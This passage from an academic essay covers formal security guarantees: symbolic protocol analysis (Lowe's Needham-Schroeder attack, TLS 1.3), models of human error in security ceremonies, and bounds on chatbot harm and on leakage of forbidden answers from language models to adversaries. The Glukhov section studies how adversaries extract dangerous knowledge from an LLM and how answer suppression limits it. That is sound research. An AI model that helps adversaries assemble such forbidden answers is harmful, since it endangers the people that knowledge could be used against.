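Suppose an attacker has collected $\langle k_1,k_2\rangle$, $\langle k_3,a\rangle$ and $\mathrm{senc}(n,\langle k_1,k_3\rangle)$. He can take $k_1$ from the first pair and $k_3$ from the second, join them to make the key $\langle k_1,k_3\rangle$, and decrypt the ciphertext to get $n$. Without $k_3$, no sequence of rules would give him $n$.

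The rules place no limit on time or memory, so a symbolic attacker can apply them as many times as he likes. In this respect he is stronger than the previous section's attackers, who have limited computing power. But he cannot count letters, guess a key or learn half of a message, because no rule allows it.

### The flaw in the Needham-Schroeder protocol

Needham and Schroeder published a public-key protocol in 1978 that lets two users check each other's identity. Each of them makes up a nonce, a random number for use in one session only. If $\{x\}_{K_b}$ means $x$ encrypted with Bob's public key, the central messages are

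$$\begin{aligned}
1.\;& A \to B: \; \{N_a, A\}_{K_b}\\
2.\;& B \to A: \; \{N_a, N_b\}_{K_a}\\
3.\;& A \to B: \; \{N_b\}_{K_b}
\end{aligned}$$

Alice sends Bob her nonce and her name in a message that only he can decrypt, so when her nonce comes back, she concludes that Bob is at the other end. Bob draws the same conclusion about Alice when he gets his own nonce back.

Seventeen years later, *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (Lowe, 1995) showed that Bob's conclusion can be false. The attack begins when Alice starts an ordinary session with Ivan, another user of the network.

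1. Alice sends Ivan $\{N_a, A\}_{K_i}$. He decrypts it with his own private key and learns $N_a$.
2. Ivan encrypts $N_a$ and Alice's name with Bob's public key and sends the result to Bob, posing as Alice.
3. Bob replies with $\{N_a, N_b\}_{K_a}$. Ivan intercepts the reply but cannot decrypt it, because he lacks Alice's private key.
4. Ivan forwards it unchanged to Alice. It has exactly the form that she expects from him.
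5. Alice decrypts it, takes $N_b$ to be Ivan's nonce and returns $\{N_b\}_{K_i}$. Ivan decrypts this and learns $N_b$.
6. Ivan sends Bob $\{N_b\}_{K_b}$, and Bob believes that he has a session with Alice.

Every step uses only the listed rules and Alice's willingness to answer a message that looks right. Lowe pointed out that if Bob is a bank, Ivan can now include both nonces in a request to transfer £1,000 from Alice's account to his own.

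Lowe's repair adds Bob's name to his reply, which becomes $\{B, N_a, N_b\}_{K_a}$. When Ivan forwards it, Alice finds Bob's name where she expected Ivan's and stops. Lowe conjectured that the new protocol was safe against every attack that doesn't depend on properties of the encryption method, and he soon had a proof. Lowe (1996), in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, used a program called FDR to find the attack automatically and to show that the repaired protocol was secure in a small system. He then proved by hand that if the small system is secure, so is a system of any size.

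It is debatable whether Lowe found a flaw at all. Cortier and Kremer quote Needham and Schroeder's own statement that they offered their service to people who "choose to communicate securely", which leaves out a dishonest user such as Ivan. That assumption may have been reasonable in 1978, but Cortier and Kremer consider it untenable now that computers run malware and people connect to criminals' servers by mistake. By 1995, people expected the same protocol to withstand a different class of attackers.

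### What a proof about TLS 1.3 covers

Researchers have since used symbolic models to find mistakes in widely used systems. Cortier and Kremer mention that researchers designing a formal model of Google's single sign-on protocol discovered a flaw, later corrected, that let a dishonest website impersonate its users at other sites. Another team found previously unknown attacks on more than ten commercial security tokens. Tools that automate the analysis sometimes never finish, because when a protocol may run any number of sessions at once, no program can decide for every protocol whether it keeps its secrets.

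A larger test was TLS 1.3, a version of the protocol that secures web pages. *Automated Analysis and Verification of TLS 1.3* (2016) describes an analysis of the tenth draft using Tamarin, a program that searches for either an attack or a proof that none exists in the model. The researchers modelled the several kinds of handshake, in which browser and server first agree on keys, and allowed unlimited simultaneous sessions. The draft met its goals for authenticated key exchange, whether only the server proves its identity or both sides do. The researchers also modelled a proposed feature for letting the browser's user prove their identity later in the session, and their project page describes an attack on it.

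Cremers, Horvat and colleagues (2017) describe the limits of such a result in *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3*. It concerns the logic of the protocol, where an earlier version had failed. It treats the cryptography as a black box, and it covers the written specification but not software written from it. The work was also not fully automatic, because Tamarin needs considerable help from its users on models this complex.

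### Real ciphertexts are strings of bits

An actual ciphertext is a string of bits, and an attacker can perform any computation on it. Prost (2023), in *Introduction à la sécurité informatique*, gives the one-time pad with a repeated key as a counterexample to the symbolic view. The scheme encrypts each message by adding the key to it, so an eavesdropper can cancel out the key by combining two ciphertexts. None of the deduction rules above combines two ciphertexts, so a symbolic proof would wrongly show the scheme to be secure.

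More general symbolic models allow equations between terms, so a modeller can add an operation for this purpose, but only if she already knows about the property. A proof by reduction covers every efficient method of attack, so she doesn't have to list them.

Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, defends assuming perfect encryption on practical grounds. No protocol could be secure if its encryption were not, and models that assume it exist to find attacks that bypass encryption. This is a good reason to use the models to find flaws, but a weaker reason to trust them when they find none.

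Martín Abadi and Phillip Rogaway published a mathematical reply in 2000, the first computational soundness theorem. The symbolic model treats two formal messages as indistinguishable if they match, apart from the names of the keys, after every ciphertext that the attacker has no key for is replaced with a blank box. Abadi and Rogaway proved that the corresponding bit strings are then also indistinguishable to every efficient attacker, in the sense of the indistinguishability game.

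The theorem applies only to encryption with shared keys and attackers who just listen. The encryption must hide more than semantic security requires, including the message's length and whether two ciphertexts use the same key, because the blank boxes also hide these. The messages must not contain key cycles, as when one person encrypts key 1 with key 2 and another encrypts key 2 with key 1. In the usual game, the attacker chooses the two messages without knowing the secret key, so the definition doesn't cover messages that contain that key.

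In *Justifying a Dolev-Yao Model under Active Attacks*, Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) presented a set of idealised operations that researchers can use much like Dolev and Yao's, together with a real implementation that is provably secure against attackers who actively interfere. They used this model to prove Lowe's repaired protocol secure with actual cryptography. Dowling et al. (2021) proved more directly that the TLS 1.3 handshake produces keys with the intended security properties under standard cryptographic assumptions. Both results give a reason, beyond the modeller's own judgment, to think that an efficient attacker gains nothing by going outside the listed operations.

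### People at the ends of a protocol

So far, Alice and Bob have decrypted messages, checked every part and never skipped a step, as computers would. But in many protocols, the person at one end has to type a password, copy a code or press a button to confirm a payment. A security ceremony is a protocol together with the people who take part in it, including what passes between them on screens, in speech or on paper. *What Are the Threats?* (Sempreboni, Bella and colleagues, 2019) traces the term to a 2007 paper by Carl Ellison.

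They also argue that the Dolev-Yao attacker suits protocols better than ceremonies. In a protocol analysis, one all-powerful attacker faces participants who do exactly what they should. In a ceremony, a theft may need a bug in a website, a user who makes a bad choice and a fraudster who talks her into it, even though the three are not coordinated. Modelling all of this as one attacker hides which combination caused the theft.

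In *Modeling Human Errors in Security Protocols*, Basin, Radomirović and Schmid (2016) present what they describe as the first formal model of such errors. The people in the model can send, receive, join and split messages, but they need a computer to encrypt anything. They can remember any number of items, each with a tag, such as "password", that represents what the person takes it to be. An error is any departure from the person's part in the protocol, whatever the reason.

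Basin and colleagues distinguish four kinds of people:

- An infallible human follows the protocol exactly. Most analyses assume such people, though Basin and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic.
- A skilled human knows the protocol but can make a fixed number of slips, such as forgetting to check a name on a screen.
- An untrained human knows nothing about the protocol and may do anything the model allows, including whatever the attacker suggests.
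- A rule-based human doesn't know the protocol either, but always keeps a few simple rules.

They compare these people by the runs of the system that each makes possible. Let $T(U)$ be the set of all runs that can occur with an untrained human. A human who keeps the rules in a set $R$ makes possible only

$$T(R) = \{\, \tau \in T(U) : \tau \text{ obeys every rule in } R \,\}.$$

Adding a rule removes runs, and allowing a skilled human another slip adds some. People are only partially ordered by the runs they allow, because two people may each allow runs that the other rules out. A protocol that is secure in every run of a set is also secure in every run of any subset. A proof about the untrained human, whose runs include everyone else's, therefore applies to everybody in the model.

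At that end of the order, no protocol can keep a secret that an untrained human knows, because the attacker can ask for it. The unrestricted reader of the first section poses a similar problem, since that reader responds to any wording with a disaster. But an untrained human does not make every guarantee worthless, because a server may still be able to establish other facts about who did what.

Basin and colleagues formalise four rules that a person might keep. The first two concern what the person sends, and the others what the person accepts:

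- NoTell: never send anybody an item with a given tag. An example is a private key.
- NoTellExcept: send such an item only to one named recipient, and only over a channel that the attacker cannot read. This suits a password, which is useless if its owner can never enter it.
- NoGet: reject every item with a given tag, such as a link to a supposed software update.
- ICompare: on receiving an item with a given tag, check that it matches the item with that tag that you knew at the start.

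The rules apply throughout a run, so a person can follow them without knowing which step the protocol has reached. Anyone else on the network may be untrained, and the attacker can trick as many of these people as he likes to help him attack the one person whose security is being analyzed.

### A password, a button and a code

In their first case study, Basin and colleagues analyse MP-Auth, a protocol for logging in through a computer that an attacker may control. The user has a clean phone that stores the server's public key. She enters the server's name on the computer, checks the name on the phone and types her password only into the phone. The phone encrypts the password, and the computer passes the result to the server.

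Tamarin proves that, for an infallible human, the login guarantees to the server that she and her phone took part. It finds an attack for an untrained human, who may type the password into the infected computer. NoTellExcept is enough to restore both guarantees, so a user who enters her password only on the phone is safe even if she understands nothing else about the protocol.

Confirming a payment is harder. The user enters the payment on the computer, the server sends the details to her phone, and she presses OK if they are right. An attacker can submit a payment of his own, and an untrained user will press OK without checking the details.

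None of the four rules prevents this, alone or in combination. ICompare applies only when the user receives the details, but she can press OK without receiving anything. NoTell could forbid her to send "OK", but then nobody could confirm a payment, and the protocol would meet the definition of security only because the server never accepted one. Basin and colleagues exclude such cases by also requiring at least one run in which the protocol achieves its purpose.

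They therefore change the protocol. The phone now shows a fresh code next to the payment details, and the user confirms by typing the code. An untrained user may still copy it without checking the payment. But nobody can copy the code without receiving the message that contains the details, and a user who follows ICompare will reject that message if the details are wrong. ICompare could not protect the user in the old design because it did not apply there, but with that one rule, Tamarin proves the new version secure.

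### Six ways to log in with a phone

The second case study compares MP-Auth with five other systems that use a phone, again assuming that an attacker controls the computer. In Cronto, the phone scans an encrypted picture on the computer's screen and turns it into a one-time password. Google 2-Step combines an ordinary password with a code sent by text message, while OTP over SMS uses only a texted one-time password. In Phoolproof, the user picks the server on the phone, which then signs a challenge from that server. In Sound-Proof, the phone and the computer both record the surrounding noise and the phone checks that the recordings match, so the user has no code to copy.

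Basin and colleagues test for three properties. Entity authentication means that the user herself has done something since the server began the session. Device authentication means the same for her phone, which the researchers assume she always carries. Message authentication means that she sent the message the server accepts, such as a payment order. Most of the systems were designed for logging in, so the researchers added a message where possible to test this last property.

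| Protocol | What a login establishes | Least careful user for whom it does | Least careful user for whom messages are authentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cronto | The user took part | Untrained | One who compares messages (payment version) |
| Google 2-Step | The user took part | Untrained | One who compares messages |
| OTP over SMS | The user took part | Untrained | One who compares messages |
| MP-Auth | The user and phone took part | One who types the password only into the phone | Infallible; with the added code, one who compares messages |
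| Phoolproof | The phone took part | Untrained | Untrained |
| Sound-Proof | The phone took part | Untrained | None, even if infallible |

Phoolproof does not show that the user took part in a login, because an attacker who captured her password earlier can enter it while she is doing something else. But it is the only one of the six that protects messages for an untrained user. She types the message into the phone, and the phone signs it before it reaches the infected computer, so the attacker cannot alter it. In Sound-Proof, the message cannot bypass that computer. An earlier comparison gave Cronto and Phoolproof equal marks in every security category, and they differ only when the model includes human mistakes.

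These guarantees are narrower than they sound, because neither definition requires the user's actions to be in her interest. If a caller persuades an untrained user to read out a texted code, he can log in as her, yet entity authentication still holds because she acted during the session. Likewise, a fraudster can talk a Phoolproof user into typing "pay Ivan £1,000" on her own phone, and the message is still authentic because she sent it.

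The results for rule-based users also depend on real people keeping rules like these, which Basin and colleagues expect but their paper doesn't test. They cite experiments in which people failed to recognise fraudulent websites even when instructed to look for them. In the psychology that inspired the model, people also sometimes misapply rules they know, but the model's rule-based humans never do. Basin and colleagues acknowledge that most people combine both kinds of fallibility. They would like to model somebody who usually keeps a rule and sometimes slips, but this would dramatically increase the number of possible runs.

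### Lattices of threats and mutated ceremonies

Sempreboni and colleagues looked for a way to choose among the many possible classes of people. They label a person's actions as normal, errors or deliberate choices, and a machine's as normal, buggy or malicious. Each person or machine may show neither kind of deviation, either one or both, so a ceremony with one person and two machines has $4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$ combinations. Working through such combinations for a Danish commuter ticket on mobile phones, they found a new vulnerability that requires both an outside attacker and a malicious phone held by the ticket holder.

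In *Modelling human threats in security ceremonies*, Bella, Giustolisi and Schürmann (2022) define four models of what a threatening person can do. They arrange combinations of these threats in a lattice, an ordering in which any two combinations have a smallest combination that includes both. The strongest model combines all four. When a security property fails against it, they check the weaker combinations one by one to find those against which the property holds. In their models, everyone in the ceremony is a potential threat, and people can hand objects or information directly to one another.

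Their examples are deposit-return systems, in which a shopper gets money back for returning a bottle. Two systems in use failed some of the properties, while a variant the researchers designed met all of them. This kind of analysis is more informative than a single verdict because it identifies the human behaviour a system can tolerate, but it can only rank threats that somebody has already put into the model.

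Sempreboni and Viganò (2023) start from the correct ceremony and alter it. Their tool, X-Men, applies mutations, which are systematic changes to what a person does, and then changes the behaviour of the other participants to match. For instance, if a customer skips a step, the machine may have to continue without a message it would normally receive. Tamarin then checks each altered ceremony for attacks. In three case studies based on real systems, X-Men found several vulnerabilities, some previously unknown.

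In *User Identification Procedures with Human Mutations*, Quamara and Viganò (2025) applied an extended version of X-Men to a visitor kiosk intended for the Rome headquarters of Poste Italiane, the Italian post office. A guest scans a QR code from the invitation and receives an email with a link. Clicking the link proves that the guest can read that email account, and the kiosk then issues a code that opens the turnstile. The researchers considered guests who skip, add or reorder steps, or who replace one message with another. They included no outside attacker, so any failure came from an honest mistake and the system's response to it.

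Some of these mistakes broke the kiosk's security goals. A guest with two bookings might click the link for the wrong one, and if the booking system failed to notice, the kiosk would approve the wrong visit. A guest who scanned the invitation again instead of clicking the link would receive another link, because nothing enforced the order of the steps. Someone who scanned two different invitations could start two identifications at once. The finished kiosk may not have these faults, because X-Men also alters the machine's behaviour, so Quamara and Viganò recommend asking the designers and testing the real system to rule out false alarms.

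The paper is less clear about a guest who shows the code for another booking from the start. Its summary of results lists this as an attack, but when it discusses what appears to be the same case, it says that Tamarin detects no attack, because the wrong code replaces the right one throughout and nothing looks inconsistent. It adds that the kiosk could still admit the guest by mistake, and suggests checking the current time against the booking time.

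The kiosk also has an animated receptionist that runs on a large language model. It answers guests' questions and gives them safety instructions. None of this conversation appears in the formal model, where guest and kiosk exchange only QR codes, links, and the place and time of a visit. Basin and colleagues make a similar simplification in modeling a user who compares a payment with the details she wrote down. They assume that her note records what she intended and that she will not misinterpret it.

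These models can restrict whether a person reveals a password, accepts a link or checks one item against another. They could represent a chatbot's answer about blood pressure tablets as an item that Ben receives, stores, compares or passes on, but they have no rule that leads from that answer to his decision to stop taking the tablets.

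## The case that no useful bound covers every reader

Without a rule for predicting Ben's decision from a chatbot's answer, a cautious modeller can allow for every possible decision, but then the chatbot is safe only if it says nothing. A short arithmetic proof establishes this, including for systems that choose their replies at random, as most chatbots do. The proof also shows how much such a system could help anyone while keeping its added harm below a given limit.

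### The largest added harm

Let $P(y)$ be the probability that the system gives the reply $y$ to one fixed request, such as the question about dizziness, and let $P_0(y)$ be the probability under the null output. If the null output is silence, $P_0$ is 1 for silence and 0 for everything else. Harm runs from 0, for none, to 1, for the worst outcome the guarantee considers. A reader responds to each reply with an action that does some amount of harm, so each reader determines a function $h$ from replies to numbers between 0 and 1. If the class contains every reader, and people can do every degree of harm, $h$ can be any such function.

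The harm that the system adds for one reader, compared with the null output, is

$$\sum_y h(y)\,\bigl[P(y) - P_0(y)\bigr].$$

This sum is largest for a reader who responds with full harm to every reply that is more probable under $P$ than under $P_0$, and with no harm to any other reply. The maximum is therefore

$$\sum_{y:\,P(y)>P_0(y)} \bigl[P(y)-P_0(y)\bigr] \;=\; \frac12 \sum_y \bigl|P(y)-P_0(y)\bigr|.$$

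Statisticians call this quantity the total variation distance between $P$ and $P_0$. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no reply can come from both.

Suppose the chatbot stays silent with probability 0.2, gives a short answer with probability 0.5 and a longer one with probability 0.3. Both answers are more probable than under the null output, so the worst reader causes a disaster after either answer and does nothing after silence. The added harm is $0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8$, the probability that the chatbot says anything. For any system whose null output is silence, the worst reader's added harm equals the probability that the system speaks. If the added harm must be at most $e$ for every reader, the system can speak with probability at most $e$.

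With $e = 0.01$, the system can reply to a request with a probability of at most 1 per cent. A system that always gives the same reply to a given request must therefore stay silent, because its distance from silence is either 0 or 1. The limit also ignores the content of the replies. By this measure, a chatbot that answers one request in a hundred with excellent medical advice adds as much harm as one that answers one in a hundred with dangerous nonsense.

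The same limit applies to the good that the system can do. Let $u(y)$, again between 0 and 1, measure how well off Anna is after the reply $y$. This too is a function from replies to numbers between 0 and 1, so the class contains a reader whose harm $h$ equals $u$ for every reply. A limit on that reader's added harm is also a limit on Anna's added benefit:

$$\sum_y u(y)\,\bigl[P(y)-P_0(y)\bigr] \le e.$$

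If Anna's well-being is 0.2 after silence and 0.9 after a good answer, a chatbot that always answers her raises it by 0.7. A chatbot that must keep $e$ at 0.01 can answer her at most one time in a hundred, which raises her well-being by 0.007 on average.

The limit becomes more restrictive in longer conversations. If the limit of 0.01 covers a hundred requests together, the chance that the system answers at least one of them must be at most 1 per cent. A system that decides independently each time could then answer only about one request in ten thousand.

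The one-time pad avoids this conflict because only the officer, not the enemy, has the key. But an honest reader and a dangerous one receive the same answer, and both can understand it.

### An impossibility theorem for databases

The argument so far relies on readers who may react to a text in any way. A theorem about databases has a similar conclusion, but its attacker only combines two facts.

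Statistical databases publish facts about a population and are supposed to keep facts about individuals private. In 1977 the statistician Dalenius proposed that access to such a database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they could not have learned without it. This standard resembles semantic security, with the published statistics in place of the ciphertext. Dwork and Naor (2010) proved in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that useful databases cannot meet it in general.

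Their opening example treats a person's exact height as a secret. Somebody hears that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. On its own, this tells him little. If he then learns from a database of average heights by nationality that Lithuanian women average 66 inches, he knows that Gross is 64 inches tall. Gross need not be in the database, so leaving out her record would not have protected her.

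Auxiliary information is something the attacker knows from another source. Dwork and Naor's proof shows how to construct, for almost any useful database, a piece of auxiliary information that reveals a secret when combined with the published data. Suppose a hospital is about to publish the number of smokers among its patients, but keeps secret whether a patient called Dora has diabetes. An insider who has seen the records tells a friend that Dora has diabetes if and only if the number of smokers is even. The friend learns practically nothing from this at first, because the number is about as likely to be odd as even, but once the hospital publishes it, he can work out whether Dora has diabetes.

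The hint is a one-bit secret encrypted with a one-time pad. The key is whether the published number is odd or even, so everyone who reads the hospital's statistics has the key.

The general construction replaces the number of smokers with a string $w$, which contains the answers to a list of questions that the database helps people answer.

1. A generator of auxiliary information, which can see the whole database, finds a secret $y$ of $\ell$ bits whose discovery would count as a breach of privacy.
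2. It works out $w$. Some values of $w$ may be likelier than others, so it applies a randomness extractor, a function that distils a shorter and almost perfectly random string from an uneven one. With the help of a random seed $s$, this produces $\ell$ bits called $r$.
3. It gives the attacker the hint $z = (s,\; y \oplus r)$.
4. The attacker learns $w$ from the database, uses $s$ to compute $r$, and cancels $r$ to obtain $y$.

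Someone who has the hint but no access to the database sees only a seed and a string that looks random. Dwork and Naor compare the attacker with such a person, whom they call a simulator, and show that

$$\Pr[\text{attacker finds a secret}] - \Pr[\text{simulator finds a secret}] \;\ge\; 1 - (\gamma + \mu + \varepsilon + 2^{-\ell}).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the probability that the database contains no secret of the right length, $\varepsilon$ measures how far the extractor's output is from perfect randomness, and $\mu$ is the chance that someone with access to the database but no hint finds a secret. If $\gamma$ and $\mu$ are both 0.01, $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and the secret has 20 bits, the attacker succeeds at least 99 per cent of the time and the simulator succeeds at most about 1.1 per cent of the time.

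The theorem needs three assumptions. First, there must nearly always be a secret to leak, since otherwise privacy is trivial. Second, the database must protect its secrets reasonably well from people without hints, so the theorem applies to designs that would pass a less demanding test. Third, the useful answers must be hard to guess in advance. Dwork and Naor measure this by min-entropy, which is $k$ bits if the most likely value has a probability of $2^{-k}$. They require the min-entropy to be somewhat more than three times the length of the secret, because the answers may be related to the secret and must still have enough randomness left for the key. For the 20-bit secret above, about 80 bits are enough.

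A database that adds random errors to its answers is still vulnerable to the attack. The generator cannot predict which errors the attacker will see, so the two might compute different keys. Dwork and Naor solve this with a fuzzy extractor, which supplies a public string that lets anyone with a nearly correct version of $w$ recover the same key. Suppose the database answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets up to 20 of them wrong each time. Any two sets of answers differ in at most 40 places, so a fuzzy extractor that tolerates 40 differences is enough. Adding more errors would eventually defeat the extractor, but it would also make the answers less useful.

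Limiting the attacker's computing power, the usual remedy in cryptography, does not help here either. If the generator can find a secret efficiently when it has the data, the rest of the procedure takes little computation. Dwork and Naor conclude that "the obstacle is usefulness itself". They responded to their theorem by arguing for differential privacy, a relative guarantee.

The theorem is about discovering secrets, so it does not directly cover someone who misreads medical advice. But it does remove the hope of getting a guarantee about text just by excluding bizarre reactions and keeping only readers who reason correctly from what they know. Dwork and Naor's attacker reasons correctly, and he is dangerous because of a sentence he heard somewhere else. A modeller would therefore also have to limit what readers already know.

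### A limit on dangerous knowledge

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of analysis to language models, but defines harm more narrowly than the unrestricted bound does. The adversary wants the answer to a malicious question, such as a request for the code of a computer virus, and the only harm that counts is that he becomes more confident of an answer he should not have. The guarantee also covers only adversaries whose prior beliefs belong to a stated set. An adversary's prior beliefs are how probable he thought the various answers were before he consulted the system.

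Let $A$ be the set of forbidden answers, $p(a)$ the adversary's prior probability for the answer $a$, and $p(a \mid y)$ his probability after the reply $y$. The leakage of the reply is

$$\sum_{a \in A} p(a \mid y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a \mid y)}{p(a)}.$$

Suppose the adversary thinks four answers are equally likely, and only one of them is correct and forbidden. If a reply makes him certain of that answer, the leakage is $1 \times \log_2 4 = 2$ bits. A reply that convinces him of a harmless answer leaks nothing by this measure, even if he learns a great deal from it. The system meets the standard if its expected leakage stays below a chosen limit for every prior in the collection and every set of questions, up to a fixed size, that the adversary may ask.

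Glukhov and colleagues prove that a simple method meets this standard for a single question. The system returns its real answer with probability $t$ and otherwise returns something safe, such as an empty reply. The safe reply leaks nothing, so the expected leakage is $t$ times what it would have been, and the system can set

$$t = \min\!\left(\frac{\text{limit}}{\text{largest leakage}},\; 1\right).$$

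If the largest leakage is 2 and the limit is 0.02, then $t = 0.02/2 = 0.01$, and the system releases 1 per cent of its answers. If an empty reply is worth nothing to an honest user, that user gets 1 per cent of the uncensored system's benefit.

Asking more questions further reduces the share of answers the system can release. When the answers are independent in a suitable sense, the leakage limits for separate questions add up. To keep the total leakage over ten questions to 0.02, the system can allow 0.002 for each and release one answer in a thousand.

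The result also depends heavily on which prior beliefs the collection includes. An adversary who gave the correct answer a one-in-a-million chance and then becomes certain of it has gained about 20 bits, which would cut the share of released answers to about 0.1 per cent. If the collection includes priors that give the correct answer a probability arbitrarily close to zero, as the widest class of adversaries does, and some reply would make the adversary certain of that answer, then the largest leakage has no upper limit and this method too can release nothing.

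Other methods might do better, so Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit on an honest user's benefit under any method that meets their standard. They measure this benefit as the information the user gains about some question of their own. It can be at most the leakage limit plus two quantities. The first is how uncertain the answer to the user's question would remain to someone who knew the answer to the adversary's. The second is how much the reply strengthens the adversary's belief in harmless answers.

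These two quantities allow useful replies. Someone who asks how to mend a bicycle chain wants knowledge that has almost nothing to do with computer viruses, so the theorem permits a large benefit, although it does not promise that any method achieves it. If an honest user wants the same fact as the adversary, the first quantity is zero, and the user can gain no more than the limit unless the reply steers the adversary towards harmless answers.

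This improves on the total variation argument. The limit on harm no longer caps every kind of benefit, because Glukhov and colleagues named both the harm and the adversaries in advance. But their guarantee covers very little of what can go wrong when people read. It doesn't cover what happened to Ben or Carla, because their chatbots told them nothing forbidden.

### Sound models and exact models

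Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can build a world model good enough to predict which answers will do harm. With such a model, a developer might not need a list of forbidden facts.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols and never to the world. His example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to prove that certain internal flaws would not make its software fail. The proof did not cover the landing, or a short circuit in the computer that ran the software. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would have left the other 80 per cent.

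He considers people much harder to model than a landing. Suppose a developer wants to prove that a chatbot's answers can never serve as misinformation. The recipient of an answer might post it on social media, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger anywhere in the world, so the developer cannot know in advance whose minds to model. Making sure every answer is true would not be enough either, because true statements and genuine photographs can mislead people out of context.

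Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, makes a more general argument in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. A developer who proves that an AI is safe according to a world model must still show that the model matches reality. Reality is complicated and partly unknown, and a model cannot include a mechanism that nobody has discovered. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods, but would rather researchers directly examine what might go wrong.

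Ammann, who later wrote ARIA's revised plan, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She accepts that the guarantees concern a model and that no model is perfect, but replies that an inexact model can support a guarantee as long as it is sound, meaning that everything it implies is true. For example, a model that implies only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees is sound if the temperature does stay below 50. It gives no exact value, but for some purposes an engineer needs only the limit.

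Her most detailed example is viruses. Dickson had argued that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the whole body over several years. Ammann agrees that this would be necessary to predict how often the patient will cough. But she suggests that showing a virus cannot infect people at all would only require examining each of its proteins together with each protein on the surface of human cells, to check whether any pair could let the virus in. Overapproximations usually exclude some useful things, and this test would rule out some useful gene therapies, which also have to enter cells.

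This is a good answer to the demand for exactness. Ammann also fairly points out that any other approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world too, and often leaves them unstated. But the virus example works because there is a biological bottleneck. On her account, a virus has to enter a cell before it can infect anyone, so a modeller who rules out entry also rules out all the later steps, including those the modeller does not understand.

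For text, a sound model has to allow for every possible reader. Nobody has a theory that rules out any particular reaction to a sentence, so the only model certain to be sound allows every reaction. The total variation argument then applies, and under that model only silence can be approved. The reader's mind has no equivalent of the cell membrane. The only step common to every harmful reading is that the reader received something other than the null output, and a system that blocks this step produces no text. Worden mentions the same limiting case for neural networks in general, which are safe if someone discards all their outputs.

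Ammann also recommends a runtime monitor, a program that compares events with the model's predictions and switches to a more cautious mode when they don't match. This makes sense for a power grid, where instruments report the voltage many times a second. A chatbot usually can't detect that Ben is leaving his tablets in the drawer, and by the time he mentions it, the answer has already harmed him.

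She does not claim that the approach extends this far. She thinks it suits subjects that science understands well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and works less well where the outcome depends on what individual people do. She does not consider it promising for building safe chatbots, because natural language is so open that formally defining safety seems intractable.

Much disagreement about other uses remained in the published discussion of her reply. One commenter, apparently Hatfield-Dodds, called it "risible" to claim that sound, non-vacuous models are feasible, and asked for a working demonstration instead of more argument. Another defended the approach as a young field with funded projects under way. A third asked how anyone would produce a sound model of human psychology. The most specific suggestion was to assume that people are safe from any message shorter than some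 number of bits. Even one bit could harm an unrestricted reader, and the commenter who suggested this limit for people admitted that nobody knows a good value for it.

### The objection that the worst reader is contrived

A natural objection is that no such person exists. The worst reader in the total variation argument does harm after exactly the replies that the system tends to give, and does none after silence. He has no motive or personality that would explain this. The database theorem is open to a similar objection. Dwork and Naor call their own adversary "arguably contrived", and the insider who prepared the hint about Dora could more easily have told his friend the diagnosis.

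Cryptographers seldom face this complaint, because they give up little by covering absurd attackers along with plausible ones. An otherwise useful AI system would have to say nothing to cover the implausible readers. Whether those readers exist therefore matters far more than whether absurd attackers exist does for encryption.

To cap the benefit to one honest reader, however, the argument needs only one other reader whom the same replies harm as much as they help the first. Such pairs are easy to imagine for some requests. A parent and a poisoner may both ask which garden plants are deadly, and the same answer would help the parent protect a child and the poisoner kill someone. The argument also works when the harm is smaller than the benefit. If the second reader's harm is always a tenth of the first reader's benefit, a limit of 0.01 on added harm caps the benefit at 0.1. This cap is looser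 than the 0.01 that equal harm would give, but it is still severe for a system that could have raised the honest reader's well-being by 0.7.

Ben is also a realistic reader, and he alone is enough to restrict the chatbot. Suppose his expected harm is 0.1 if the chatbot stays silent and 0.8 if it gives the answer about side effects. The answer adds 0.7, so to keep his added expected harm to 0.01, the chatbot could give it with a probability of at most $0.01/0.7$, or about 1.4 per cent.

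But Ben's case also shows where the objection succeeds. If the chatbot told him not to stop his tablets, he would probably be fine. For a known person or list of people, a developer can look for wording that harms none of them. If the class of readers is unrestricted, this search is hopeless and the bound is empty, because every new wording has its own worst reader, who reacts to it as Ben reacted to the first one. Whether such readers actually exist for every wording is an empirical question that cannot be settled by arithmetic. For a request about deadly plants they may well exist, because the fact itself is dangerous however it is worded. For a question about a library's opening hours, it is hard to think of even one.

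In *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2023) apply a careful version of the objection to databases. Dwork and Naor's construction works only if the useful answers are harder to guess than the secret, because the answers have to supply the key that hides it. Saeidian and colleagues propose that a database should count as useful when it reveals facts about the population that someone who knew the population well could have predicted, and that it should protect facts that even such a person could not guess. On this view, Terry Gross's privacy is not breached if the published average is an accurate estimate from a large sample, since anyone who knew the distribution of women's heights could have worked out her height from the hint alone.

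They define leakage as the logarithm of the largest factor by which an answer can raise the probability of correctly guessing any feature of the data. They prove that if the leakage is at most $\varepsilon$ under the true distribution of the data, the system never reveals with certainty a feature whose min-entropy exceeds $\varepsilon$. This holds whatever the adversary believed beforehand, provided that he had not ruled out any possible database.

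In one of the paper's examples, a database lists 200 people, each of whom has a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 of being a woman, and somebody asks whether more than 20 of them are women. The answer is almost certainly yes. The paper's formula puts the leakage from that answer below $10^{-10}$, whereas revealing any one person's gender would require a leakage of at least 0.36. The database can therefore answer truthfully without adding random errors.

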